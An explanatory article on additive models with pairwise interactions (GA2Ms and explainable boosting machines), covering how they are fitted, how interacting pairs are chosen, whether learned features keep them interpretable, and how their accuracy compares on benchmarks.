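# Additive models with pairwise interactions, and whether they stay interpretable when their features are learned

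## What are these models, and what makes them readable?

A generalised additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up functions, one for each input. A GAM for the risk of dying from pneumonia has separate curves for age, body temperature, blood pressure and other inputs. To predict a patient's risk, you read one value off each curve and add them up. Statisticians introduced the method in the 1980s. In the 2010s, machine-learning researchers began to fit the curves with ensembles of decision trees and to add a small number of functions that take two inputs at once. This extended model, the GA2M, is nearly as accurate as far more complex models on many tables of data, and a doctor can still inspect every part of it. The inputs in those tables are mostly quantities like age, whose meaning people knew before they trained the model. The same models can also use numbers that a neural network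 has produced from an image or a text, but it is much less certain what those numbers mean.

### From straight lines to curves

Linear regression is the simplest additive model. It predicts a quantity y from inputs x₁ to xₙ as

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

and each coefficient b gives the change in the prediction when its input rises by one unit. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as death or survival, the formula needs an adjustment, because a straight line eventually runs below 0 and above 1 and a probability cannot. Logistic regression therefore adds up its terms on a different scale, the log-odds. If p is the probability of death, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.197. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, and there is no upper or lower limit.

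The link function g converts the expected outcome to the scale on which the model's terms are added, and the sum of those terms is called the score. In ordinary linear regression, g leaves the expected outcome unchanged. In logistic regression, g(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and its inverse turns a score back into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

Both kinds of regression force every input to act along a straight line, so that ageing from 30 to 40 must change the score exactly as much as ageing from 80 to 90. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, dropped that restriction. They replaced each product of a coefficient and an input with a smooth function whose form the data determine:

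g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of yes. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, call each f a shape function, and the term is still used. One of their examples is a set of 1,030 measurements relating the strength of concrete to its age and ingredients. The fitted curve for cement is nearly a straight line, but the curves for water and age bend, so a single slope would misrepresent the effect of either.

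Lou and colleagues call a model interpretable if its users can understand the contribution of each input. They rank linear models highest, GAMs next, and unrestricted models, such as random forests, which can combine any number of inputs, lowest. This ranking is their own judgement, as their experiments measured accuracy, not interpretability, but a curve with many bends may well be harder to understand than a straight line.

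### Adding pairs

In a GAM the effect of one input on the score can never depend on another input. Take two drugs, A and B, and write score(1,0) for a patient who takes A alone. Whatever curves the model contains, it must satisfy

score(1,1) − score(1,0) = score(0,1) − score(0,0)

which is to say that adding drug B changes the score equally with or without drug A. If the drugs are harmless apart and dangerous together, no choice of f_A and f_B will capture the danger. Statisticians call a breach of this equality an interaction.

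Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, made room for interactions between selected pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

This is the GA2M. Its terms take at most two inputs because a heat map can show a function of two inputs on a flat page. The number of pairs is also kept small. The pneumonia model discussed below has 46 inputs and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

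Whether two inputs interact depends on the scale on which the terms add up. Lou and colleagues give the example log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. Although x₁ and x₃ are multiplied inside the logarithm, log(x₁²x₃) equals 2 log(x₁) + log(x₃), which has separate terms for x₁ and x₃, so only x₂ and x₃ interact. For the same reason, a model can be additive in log-odds but not in probabilities.

Most people who fit a GA2M today use the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) released as open-source software. The EBM builds its curves and surfaces by boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the trees before it. After training, each shape function works as a lookup table, so a reader can ignore the trees. To score a patient's age, the software finds the row for that age and reads the number there. That number is the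 term's contribution, the amount it adds to the score for one case.

### Where zero lies

A reader can interpret a contribution of +0.35 only by knowing the baseline it is measured from. Adding 5 to every point of the age curve and subtracting 5 from every point of the temperature curve leaves all the predictions unchanged, but it makes age look dangerous for everybody and temperature look protective. Both versions fit the data equally well, so the modeller has to fix the heights of the curves by convention.

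Modellers usually centre each term so that it averages zero over the training data. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) subtract the mean over the training patients from each curve and surface, then set the intercept b₀ so that the average predicted probability matches the observed death rate. A positive contribution then raises the score relative to that term's average, and a negative one lowers it. Caruana and colleagues note that centring also lets a user delete a whole term without raising or lowering the predictions on average.

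With log-odds, that benefit holds only approximately. Two patients with scores of −3.197 and −1.197 have an average score of −2.197, which corresponds to a risk of 10%, but their individual risks are 3.9% and 23.2%, which average 13.6%. Centring also ties every contribution to a particular population. If the hospitals in the study had admitted only people over 80, the curve for age would sit lower, and an 86-year-old would receive a smaller contribution from age and a larger intercept. Centring fixes only the heights of the curves and surfaces, so a surface can still contain part of what belongs in a single-input curve, and parts of curves can still shift between correlated inputs.

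### One prediction by hand

The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues has 56 terms (46 curves and 10 surfaces), whose contributions are in log-odds. They read a contribution of +0.35 off the age curve at 86 and report that a fever above 41.5 °C raises the score by at least one point. As an example, we can assume a patient with both, for whom the fever contributes exactly 1.0 and the other 54 terms contribute nothing.

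| Step | Contribution | Running score | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.197 | 10.0% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.847 | 13.6% |
| Fever above 41.5 °C | +1.0 | −0.847 | 30.0% |

The last step is 1/(1 + e^0.847), or 0.30. The fever multiplies the patient's odds of dying by e, about 2.7, and age multiplies them by about 1.4.

The baseline is rounded for illustration. Of the 14,199 patients in the data, 10.86% died, which corresponds to a baseline of about −2.105, and adding the same two contributions to that gives a risk of about 32%. The assumption about the other 54 terms is less realistic, since someone with such a fever would probably have abnormal breathing and blood values too.

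In the right-hand column of the table, the percentage points attributed to each feature depend on the order in which the features are added. Age adds 3.6 points when it comes first. If the fever comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 23.2%, and age then adds the remaining 6.8 points. The contributions in log-odds are the same in either order. The model can therefore give a doctor an exact contribution for age in log-odds, but no single figure in percentage points.

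### Exact contributions and after-the-fact explanations

The computer makes its prediction by adding the same numbers that are in the table. Nori and colleagues call these models "glassbox" models and contrast them with techniques for explaining existing "blackbox" models. Cynthia Rudin makes a similar distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She observes that an interpretable model usually obeys some constraint on its form, and lists additivity as one such constraint, though she offers no all-purpose definition of interpretability.

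An after-the-fact explanation starts from a model without such a constraint. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a well-known method by Ribeiro and colleagues that fits a second, much simpler linear model to the original model's behaviour near a single case. The user reads the linear model's coefficients, which approximate the original model more closely in some cases than in others. Lipton also criticizes saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a classifier is most sensitive to, because changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. He warns that tuning explanations to satisfy an audience may produce ones that are plausible but misleading.

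Some after-the-fact methods do return numbers that sum exactly to the prediction. The most widely used, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory. But in a GAM every 86-year-old receives the same contribution from age, because f_age depends only on age, and the reader can look up in advance what the contribution would be at 70. In an unrestricted model the effect of age may differ between two patients of the same age, so any single number for it has to summarise many different comparisons. A GA2M lies in between, because age may also contribute through a few surfaces, but the reader can see which ones and what the second input to each is.

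The curves are exact only as a description of the model. Caruana and colleagues say that their curves reflect correlations, and that adding or removing a variable and retraining would change some of the other curves.

### What the inputs have to be

Lipton distinguishes three things people mean by calling a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take it all in at once and step through its calculations in reasonable time. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training procedure behaves, for instance whether it always arrives at the same solution. It is decomposable if "each input, parameter, and calculation" has an intuitive explanation.

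The case for calling additive models interpretable rests on the third ground, decomposability. Someone could work through the 56 terms by hand for one patient, but hardly anyone could keep 46 curves and 10 heat maps in mind together, and Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for hospital readmission, with more than 4,000 terms. In either model, a reader can take out one term and understand it without the rest. Lipton equates decomposability with the sense of intelligibility that Lou and colleagues used in 2012.

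Lipton also requires that the inputs themselves be individually interpretable, which disqualifies some models whose features are anonymous or heavily engineered. He applies this condition even to linear models, the standard example of readability. In one comparison he cites, linear models came near the accuracy of recurrent neural networks only after researchers had built elaborate features for them by hand, and he considers the resulting models no longer decomposable.

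Later writers have not always kept the condition. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) repeats that every input must be readily interpretable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable methods, requires only that components such as input features, weights or shape functions "can be analyzed independently". The difference is slight for a table of clinical measurements, but the two conditions give opposite results for a GAM whose inputs are 500 unnamed numbers. The model meets the looser condition because anyone can plot and study each of the 500 curves independently. It fails Lipton's because nobody can say what the horizontal axes stand for. Lipton's version is more useful here, since a doctor can't check a curve over an unknown quantity against medical knowledge.

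Inputs differ considerably in how well they meet his condition. At one end are measured variables, such as age in years or temperature in degrees Celsius. People fix the name, unit and measurement method of each variable before they train the model, and a reader who doubts a value can measure it again.

Other inputs come from a fixed formula applied to measured variables. Examples include the number of other diseases a patient has, which is in the pneumonia data, and body mass index (weight divided by the square of height). Since the formula does not depend on the training data, a reader can recompute the value and trace it back to its sources. Anyone can understand a count of diseases, but a ratio of logarithms of six laboratory values may be as opaque as Lipton's engineered features, even though its formula is fixed.

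A learned feature is a number produced by an encoder, a trained network that turns raw data such as an image or a text into a list of numbers. Training determines what each number responds to. The number has no name or unit, and if the encoder is retrained from a different random start, the number in the same position may respond to something else. The pneumonia data, by contrast, record X-ray results as named findings, such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), so the curve for that input has a meaning that a radiologist could dispute. An encoder given the same X-ray might return 500 numbers, and the 217th, which has no name, might contribute +0.35.

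That +0.35 would be as exact as the +0.35 for age 86. It would enter the same sum and multiply the odds by the same 1.4, and its term would average zero over the same patients. It is still unclear what a reader would learn from it, or whether researchers could give such a term the kind of meaning that the curve for age had from the start by changing the encoder, the features or their labels.

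## How are they fitted, and how are the interacting pairs chosen?

Boosting starts with every curve of an EBM at zero and makes thousands of very small corrections that move the predictions towards the real outcomes. Once the curves stop improving, the software searches the remaining errors for interacting pairs of inputs and builds a surface for each of the strongest pairs.

### One curve from many small trees

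The software first divides each numerical input into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of cases. Lou and colleagues used 256 bins, so that a single byte could store each value, and found that this rarely hurt accuracy. The current EBM allows up to 1,024. Two patients whose ages fall in the same bin receive the same contribution from the age curve, so the lookup table for age has one row per bin. Missing values get their own row.

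Gradient boosting fills in the rows. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) treated boosting as a form of steepest descent, in which each new tree moves the predictions in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For squared error, that direction is the residual, which is the outcome minus the current prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. A patient who died despite a predicted risk of 10% has a residual of +0.9, and a survivor with the same predicted risk has a residual of −0.1.

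Each tree uses one input and, by default, makes one cut. It separates the low bins from the high bins and assigns each side its average residual. The software tries every possible cut and keeps the one that leaves the smallest squared error. It then multiplies the two averages by a small learning rate, such as 0.04, and adds the results to the table.

Suppose a model predicts the length of a hospital stay from age alone, and 100 patients fall into four age bins of 25. Their average residuals, from youngest to oldest, are −3, −1, +1 and +3 days. The best cut is in the middle, with averages of −2 and +2 on its two sides. Multiplying these averages by 0.04 gives table entries of −0.08, −0.08, +0.08 and +0.08. The residuals are now slightly smaller, and the next tree makes the same cut. After ten such trees, the entries are ±0.67, and the largest errors are in the outermost bins. The eleventh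 tree therefore separates one of those bins from the other three. If it separates the youngest, the entries become −0.76, −0.64, +0.70 and +0.70. Within a few hundred trees, the four entries come close to −3, −1, +1 and +3.

Each tree depends only on age, so the result is still one number per bin, however many trees the software adds. Ordinary boosting programs such as XGBoost typically grow trees six levels deep. Such a tree can combine six different inputs, and the sum of the trees then cannot be split into one table per input.

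For classification, InterpretML (2024) switched to a variant called LogitBoost in version 0.5.1. LogitBoost divides the sum of the residuals on each side of the cut by the sum of p(1 − p) over the same cases, where p is the predicted probability, instead of by the number of cases. This converts an error in probability into a step in log-odds.

### Taking turns between inputs

With several inputs, the original algorithm cycles through them in a fixed order. It fits one tree to the first input, recalculates the residuals, fits one tree to the second, and so on. It stops when its predictions for cases held out of training no longer improve.

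Backfitting, the classical method for GAMs, also goes round the inputs but takes much larger steps. At each turn it discards the old curve and fits a new one to whatever the other curves leave unexplained:

backfitting: new fⱼ = smooth(y − b₀ − sum of all the other curves)

boosting: new fⱼ = old fⱼ + 0.04 × tree(y − b₀ − sum of all the curves)

In backfitting, "smooth" usually means fitting a smoothing spline, a curve made of cubic pieces that join without kinks and penalized for bending. The procedure stops when another round no longer changes the curves.

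Step size matters most when two inputs carry the same information. If a table contains age twice, backfitting assigns the whole effect to whichever copy comes first, leaving none for the other. Boosting with a learning rate of 0.04 assigns 4% of the effect to the first copy, then 4% of the remaining 96% to the second, and so on, ending with 51% for the first and 49% for the second. Nori and colleagues say the low learning rate is meant to keep the order of the inputs from mattering. But the even split comes from the algorithm, because no data could show which of two identical columns is responsible for the effect.

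A spline bends gradually, so it blurs a sudden jump in risk at a particular value. Trees produce steps, which can follow such a jump but can also follow noise. Another reason Lou and colleagues preferred trees is that the number of parameters in a spline term grows exponentially with its number of inputs, so a surface has many more parameters to fit than a curve.

### The current software no longer cycles strictly

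InterpretML's manual page on the algorithm, *Explainable Boosting Machine*, still describes training as a "round-robin" over the features, which has been out of date since version 0.5.1, released on 8 February 2024. According to InterpretML's reference page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the default changed with that version, and the new method may produce different curves from the old one.

In the GitHub discussion thread *Some hyperparameter questions*, a maintainer of the software explains the change. Strict cycling gives every input the same number of trees, and the developers found that this overfitted some inputs and underfitted others. The maintainer suspects that late overfitting also caused some of the jaggedness in EBM curves, but says the developers needed more time to be sure.

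The newer method uses the gain, which is how much the next tree on a given input would reduce the error. Computing a tree also gives its gain with almost no extra computation. The software keeps the gains in a queue and adds the next tree on the input with the highest recorded gain. Each tree changes the residuals, so the other inputs' gains gradually go out of date, and the software occasionally recomputes the gains for all inputs.

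Two settings determine how much cycling remains. The first is the number of greedy steps per sweep step, where a greedy step goes to the input at the top of the queue. Its default was 1.5 when the maintainer wrote and is now 10. The second determines whether sweeps change the curves or only remeasure the gains, and by default they now only remeasure. A model with 100 inputs therefore goes through 100 measurements and then 1,000 greedy steps before the next sweep. Users can restore the older behaviour by setting the first number to zero.

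The change affects inputs that are correlated but not identical. Strict cycling gives both inputs a share of the effect from the first round. Greedy selection keeps choosing the stronger one until it no longer has an advantage, so the weaker one may end up with a flatter curve. Two versions of the software can therefore divide the same effect differently between the two inputs, even if their predictions are nearly the same.

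### Averaging and error bars

The software repeats this process several times. Each run, called an outer bag, trains on a different random 85% of the cases and uses the other 15% to decide when to stop. The published curve is the average of the runs, which is smoother than the curve from any single run. The developers recommend letting each run overfit slightly, because averaging removes much of the resulting noise.

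The software also uses the runs to compute the error bars around the curve, recording the standard deviation of their tables at each bin. Greenwell's *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package* calls these figures standard errors, but they are probably too small to be that. Any two runs share at least 70% of the patients, so their curves resemble each other more than curves from two separate groups of patients would. For a simple average, estimates from random 85% portions of one sample vary only about 0.42 times as much as estimates from new samples of the full size. The factor will differ for an EBM curve, which is more complicated than an average, but a doctor who reads the bars as the full uncertainty about the effect of age is likely to be overconfident. The bars also leave out any error that all the runs share, such as a fault in how the hospital recorded the data.

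An optional second layer, inner bagging, averages over random subsets within each run. In 2019 Nori and colleagues recommended 100 inner and 100 outer bags for the best results. The developers now use 14 outer bags and no inner ones, and report no observable benefit from more than 14. Twenty inner bags can still improve accuracy but make fitting about 20 times slower.

### Ranking the pairs with FAST

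The pneumonia model had 1,035 possible pairs, and a model with 5,000 inputs has about 12.5 million. Fitting a proper surface to every pair to find the useful ones would take far too long, so Lou and colleagues devised FAST, which gives each pair a quick, rough test. The test uses the residuals of the finished single-input model, from which the curves have already removed nearly everything that one input can explain by itself.

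For each pair of inputs, FAST makes one cut on each input, dividing the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries every combination of cuts and keeps the one that leaves the smallest squared error. The pairs that reduce the error most rank highest.

Take a model that predicts days in hospital from the doses of two drugs, A and B, with 25 patients in each quadrant and these average residuals:

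| | Low dose of B | High dose of B |
|---|---|---|
| Low dose of A | +1 | −1 |
| High dose of A | −1 | +1 |

A cut on A alone does not reduce the squared error. Half of the patients on a low dose of A have an average residual of +1 and the other half −1, so their overall average is 0, and the same is true of those on a high dose. A cut on B alone fails for the same reason. With both cuts, each quadrant gets its own prediction. Predicting a group's average lowers its squared error by the number of cases times the square of that average, which here is 25 × 1² = 25 per quadrant, or 100 in total. That would be all of the error if the residuals within each quadrant were equal, but it might be only a small part if they were widely scattered.

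FAST scores each position of the cross from the number of cases and the sum of the residuals in each quadrant. Going back to the cases for every position would be slow, so FAST goes through them once and records these two figures for every combination of bins. Running totals then give the figures for the lower-left quadrant at every position, since each can be built from its neighbour by adding one more row of bins. The other three quadrants follow by subtraction. In the example, the residuals sum to 0 over all patients on a low dose of A, over all patients on a low dose of B, and over all 100 patients. The quadrant with low doses of both sums to +25, so the two mixed quadrants must each sum to −25, and the last one to +25.

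With N cases and b bins per input, each pair takes on the order of b² + N steps, because it needs one pass through the cases and a fixed amount of work for each of the roughly b² crosses. The pneumonia data have 14,199 patients and 1,035 pairs, so with 64 bins per input the total is about 19 million steps. Going through all the patients again for every cross would take about 58 billion.

One cross is a crude test, however, though it works well when an interaction divides the cases into a few large regions, as in the drug example. But if the average residuals alternated between +1 and −1 on a four-by-four chessboard, with equal numbers of cases in each square, the best cross would remove only a ninth of the squared error, while a full surface could remove all of it, so FAST would rank the pair much too low. In the GitHub thread, the maintainer acknowledges that FAST is more restricted than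 the trees that later build the surfaces, but defends it as fast and easy to implement.

### Fitting the surfaces in a second stage

In principle, the best procedure would add one pair, refit the entire model, rank the remaining pairs on the new residuals, and repeat until accuracy stopped improving. Lou and colleagues describe this procedure but simplify it, because refitting a large model after every pair takes too much computation. They first fit all the single-input curves, then hold those curves fixed and fit the pairwise surfaces to the residuals. For large data sets, they rank the pairs only once, after fitting the curves, and keep as many of the top pairs as their computing power allows.

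Freezing the curves keeps the surfaces from taking over effects the curves already explain, but guaranteeing a clean division between the two requires a separate step called purification.

Boosting also builds the surfaces, but the trees need more than one cut. An ordinary tree picks the first cut that gives the largest immediate improvement, which fails in the drug example because no first cut improves anything. After the first stage this is at least approximately true of every pair, so an ordinary tree would choose its first cut more or less at random. Lou and colleagues therefore choose three cuts together. For every possible cut on the first input, they find the best cut on the second input separately for the cases above and below it. Then they repeat the search with the inputs swapped and keep the better tree. The result has four regions, like the cross that FAST uses, but the second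 input can be cut at different values on the two sides. The same running totals make the search fast, and according to the maintainer, the current software still builds its surfaces from trees of this kind.

### How well FAST finds the true pairs

To test FAST, Lou and colleagues used artificial data in which they knew which inputs interacted. Their main test function was

F(x) = π^(x₁x₂) √(2x₃) − sin⁻¹(x₄) + log(x₃ + x₅) − (x₉/x₁₀) √(x₇/x₈) − x₂x₇

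The first term makes three pairs interact (x₁ and x₂, x₁ and x₃, x₂ and x₃). The logarithm adds one pair, the term with the fraction adds six, and the last product adds one, for a total of 11 true pairs out of 45 possible. The input x₆ has no effect on the output.

With 10,000 cases, FAST ranked 10 of the 11 true pairs in the top 10 places. It ranked the eleventh, x₈ and x₁₀, below a false pair, x₁ and x₇. Lou and colleagues plotted the residuals for both pairs and found that the false pair's signal was at least as strong as the true pair's, so the missed interaction was close to the limit of what is detectable with 10,000 cases.

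Two older methods ranked all 11 correctly. One fits a model containing every pair and tests each one for significance. The other, Grove, compares a model that is allowed to use a given interaction with one that isn't, and needs new models for every pair. FAST took about 10 seconds, mostly to fit the single-input curves. Lou and colleagues describe the two older methods as three to four orders of magnitude slower, but they also say that one run of Grove took almost a week, which would make it closer to five orders slower.

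Lou and colleagues also tested FAST on randomly generated functions, and it ranked pairs less accurately when there were more inputs. They measured average precision, which equals 1 when every interacting pair ranks above every non-interacting one. With 10 inputs and a million cases, average precision was usually 1. With 100 inputs, which form 4,950 pairs, it exceeded 0.7 only with a million cases or more, and it was low when there were fewer cases than pairs. About eight bins per input worked best, because fewer bins hid some interactions and more bins caused noise to be mistaken for interactions.

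A million cases for 4,950 pairs is about 200 per pair, while the pneumonia data have about 14. The random functions were deliberately difficult, with 1,000 interactions among the 100 inputs, and a hospital's data may contain only a few strong interactions that are easier to find. Still, the inclusion of a surface for two inputs in a model of that size isn't good evidence that they interact.

False pairs do less harm if the second stage gives them little weight. Lou and colleagues made an irrelevant input, x₆, correlate with x₁, at 0.5 in one data set and 0.95 in another, so that FAST could mistake (x₂, x₆) for the true pair (x₁, x₂). When they fitted surfaces to the top 20 pairs, the false pair's weight fell quickly during boosting. They measure a term's weight by the standard deviation of its contributions, so a user can sort the finished surfaces by weight and delete the weakest.

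On real data nobody knows which pairs truly interact, so Lou and colleagues compared the pairs chosen by FAST with the same number of random ones. On Gisette, a data set with 5,000 inputs, the error rate was 3.95% without pairs, 3.53% with 1,000 random pairs and 2.91% with the 1,000 that FAST ranked highest. But on a large set of web-search results, random pairs and FAST's pairs gave the same error to two decimal places.

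### Current defaults

InterpretML's *Hyperparameters*, the manual's guide to tuning, gives these defaults:

| Setting | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum leaves per single-input tree | 2 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| Smoothing rounds for curves | 75 | 500 |
| Maximum bins per input for curves | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Maximum bins per input for surfaces | 64 | 64 |
| Pairs, as a multiple of the number of inputs | 3 | 5 |
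| Outer bags | 14 | 14 |
| Inner bags | 0 | 0 |
| Cases held out in each run | 15% | 15% |
| Greedy steps per step of a sweep | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum rounds | 50,000 | 50,000 |

During the smoothing rounds at the start of training, the software heavily restricts the trees so that they fit only the broad shape of each curve.

Several of these values are recent, and the developers have changed their minds about at least one, the number of leaves. In the GitHub thread, the maintainer considered three leaves best for most data sets and called two "pretty bad". The default for classification became two in March 2025, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*. The tuning guide now recommends two leaves for inputs whose effect changes smoothly, and three for categories or for effects with many sharp jumps.

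The number of pairs affects readability most. Greenwell fitted a default EBM with version 0.6.9 to data on 85 characteristics of insurance customers and got 85 curves and 77 surfaces, because the default was then 0.9 pairs per input. In June 2025 the developers raised the default to three pairs per input, which would produce 255 surfaces for the same data. Caruana and colleagues used 10 surfaces in their pneumonia model, which has 46 inputs. The current default would produce 138, more heat maps than any doctor is likely to study.

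The developers advise users to choose the number of pairs with interpretability in mind, perhaps by starting with too many and dropping the least important. For regression, they find that 25 to 50 pairs per input gives the best accuracy, but say this is usually too many to interpret. The default is therefore a compromise, and someone who wants a model that people can read has to set the number themselves.

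### Small networks instead of trees

A neural additive model also sums one function per input, but each function is a small neural network instead of a set of trees. Each network takes in one number and returns one number. The network for age may contain hundreds of weights, but plotting its output for every age from 18 to 100 shows its curve. A network with two inputs can represent the surface for a pair of inputs.

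The small networks differ from an EBM more in how they are trained than in the model that results. Training usually updates all the networks together rather than one at a time. After each batch of cases, it computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights at once. The curves are continuous, without the steps that trees produce, although a flexible network can still fit noise. Modellers can train several copies from different random starts and compare or average their curves, much as an EBM does with its outer bags.

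Networks also let the modeller train an encoder that supplies the inputs along with the curves. The training procedure calculates how each of the encoder's outputs should change to reduce the error, and adjusts the encoder accordingly. This doesn't work with an EBM, because a small change in an input usually leaves it in the same bin, so its contribution and the error stay the same and there is no indication of how to adjust the encoder. The modeller has to train the encoder separately and then use its fixed outputs as the EBM's inputs.

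## How much accuracy does the additive form cost?

A GA2M cannot fully represent an effect that depends on three or more inputs at once. If a drug is dangerous only to elderly patients with weak kidneys, the model has to approximate the danger with three surfaces, one for each pair of drug, age and kidney function. An unrestricted model can learn the effect directly if it has enough cases, but with too few it may learn noise instead. The additive form therefore reduces accuracy on some tables but not on others. The average loss was close to zero in the first comparisons, but it is larger against the best models of 2026.

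### The early comparisons

In 2013 Lou and colleagues tested GA2Ms on ten data sets, training on 80% of each and measuring the error on the rest. To average over data sets with different units, they divided each model's error by a GAM's error, so a GAM scores 1 and lower scores are better.

| | Five regression sets | Five classification sets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 1.52 | 1.79 |
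| GAM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GA2M | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Replacing straight lines with curves reduced the error more than adding pairs did, but the pairs closed nearly all of the remaining gap to the random forest. On three data sets the GA2M had a lower error than the forest, though by less than one standard deviation of the forest's results. Lou and colleagues suggest that complicated functions are hard to estimate from limited data, so limiting the model to single features and pairs reduces the error from noise more than it harms the fit.

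Much of the improvement from adding pairs came from two data sets, Letter and Pole. In Letter, the model sorts images of letters into two groups, using 16 numbers that summarise each image. The GAM misclassified 17.84% of the cases, the GA2M 8.62% and the random forest 6.16%. Adding pairs halved the error rate, but the GA2M still made 40% more mistakes than the forest. Pairs also halved the error on Pole, a telecommunications problem, and reduced it by 2% to 26% on the other eight data sets.

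Caruana and colleagues reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for their two hospital data sets. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC measures only the ranking, so doubling every patient's predicted odds of dying would not change it.

| | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
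|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readmission result is the stronger evidence because its test set had 100,823 patients. On that set, the AUCs of the GA2M and the boosted trees differ by only 0.0002 before rounding. The pneumonia test set had 4,352 patients, of whom about 470 died if the death rate was the same as in the full data. With so few deaths, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.01. Comparing models on the same patients cancels part of that error, but the GA2M's lead of 0.008 over the boosted trees could still be due to chance. The table also omits the neural networks from an earlier study, which beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data. That would make their AUC equal to the GA2M's or slightly higher.

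The logistic regression was at a disadvantage because it used bands that medical experts had drawn up for age and the laboratory values, including ten age bands from 18–39 to 89 and over. When Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which left it only slightly ahead of logistic regression. In these data, most of the GA2M's advantage came from learning the shape of each curve instead of using preset bands, and the pairwise interactions added 0.003 to the AUC.

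### Accuracy with ten surfaces or a thousand

The pneumonia model needed 10 surfaces, but most of the accuracy figures from 2013 come from much larger models. Lou and colleagues used every possible pair on the data sets with few inputs, such as Letter with 120 surfaces, and 1,000 pairs on the other five. Pole has 48 inputs and 1,128 possible pairs, so its model contained nearly all of them. The readmission model had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, which implies 500 surfaces.

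Caruana and colleagues would show experts every term of a model with fewer than 100 terms, but they consider it infeasible to examine all the terms carefully when there are many more. For readmission, they presented the six largest contributions for each of three patients. This makes a single prediction easier to follow, but experts would miss a fault in a term that matters for none of the three. The GA2Ms that match random forests in accuracy may therefore not be the ones people can read in full, though the pneumonia model meets both conditions.

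The accuracy lost by shortening the model depends on the data. Deleting all the pairwise surfaces leaves the GAM from the first stage of fitting. This lowers AUC by 0.003 for pneumonia and 0.004 for readmission, but doubles the error rate for Letter. A modeller can measure the loss by comparing the two stages on held-out cases. Surplus pairs make the model harder to read, but Lou and colleagues report that they do little harm to accuracy, so the lowest error alone is a poor guide to how many pairs to include.

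### Where the EBM stands now

Random forests are no longer the most accurate models to compare against. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced *TabArena*, a continuously updated benchmark that includes the EBM. They examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, after rejecting duplicates, artificial data and tables not collected for prediction. The training sets range from about 500 to 100,000 cases. For most methods, they tried the default settings and 200 random ones, and also combined the resulting models into a weighted average, or ensemble.

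TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. It compares each pair of methods on every data set, and the one with the lower error wins. A method rated 400 points above another is expected to win ten times for every loss. A random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1000.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a company's technical report on its own model, reproduces the October 2026 leaderboard, which has 99 entries for the same 51 data sets. The table below combines the two editions. LightGBM is a widely used program for boosted trees that can combine any number of inputs. All figures are for tuned ensembles, except those for the pretrained models of 2026, which ran with default settings.

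| | 2025, all sets | 2026, all sets | 2026, 38 classification sets | 2026, 13 regression sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pretrained model | 1414 | 1957 | 1929 | 2395 |
| LightGBM | 1532 | 1411 | 1416 | 1515 |
| EBM | 1292 | 1254 | 1302 | 1150 |
| Random forest | 1201 | 1173 | 1185 | 1183 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 988 | 1070 | 435 |

Ratings depend on which other methods take part, so they are comparable only within a column. In both years the EBM is ahead of the random forest overall, which agrees with the early comparisons, but clearly behind LightGBM. The 240-point gap in 2025 means that LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 80% of data sets, and the gap in 2026 corresponds to 71%.

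The EBM does worse on regression, where its rating is below even the random forest's. That rating is imprecise because it is based on only 13 data sets, and its error bar extends 190 points downwards. But the weakness fits the experience of the EBM's developers, who get their best regression accuracy with more pairs than people can read.

Elo depends on how often a method wins, not by how much. To measure the margin, Erickson and colleagues calculate the percentage by which the best method's error on each data set is lower than a given method's, then average these percentages. On the classification sets in 2026, the best error was on average 22.1% below the EBM's, 19.3% below LightGBM's and 4.1% below that of LimiX-2, the leading pretrained model. If the best method on a yes-or-no task had an AUC of 0.900, an error of 0.100, methods with these average shortfalls would have AUCs of about 0.872,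 0.876 and 0.896 respectively. LightGBM usually beats the EBM, but typically by a margin like those in the hospital data, while the EBM's gap to the pretrained models is several times larger.

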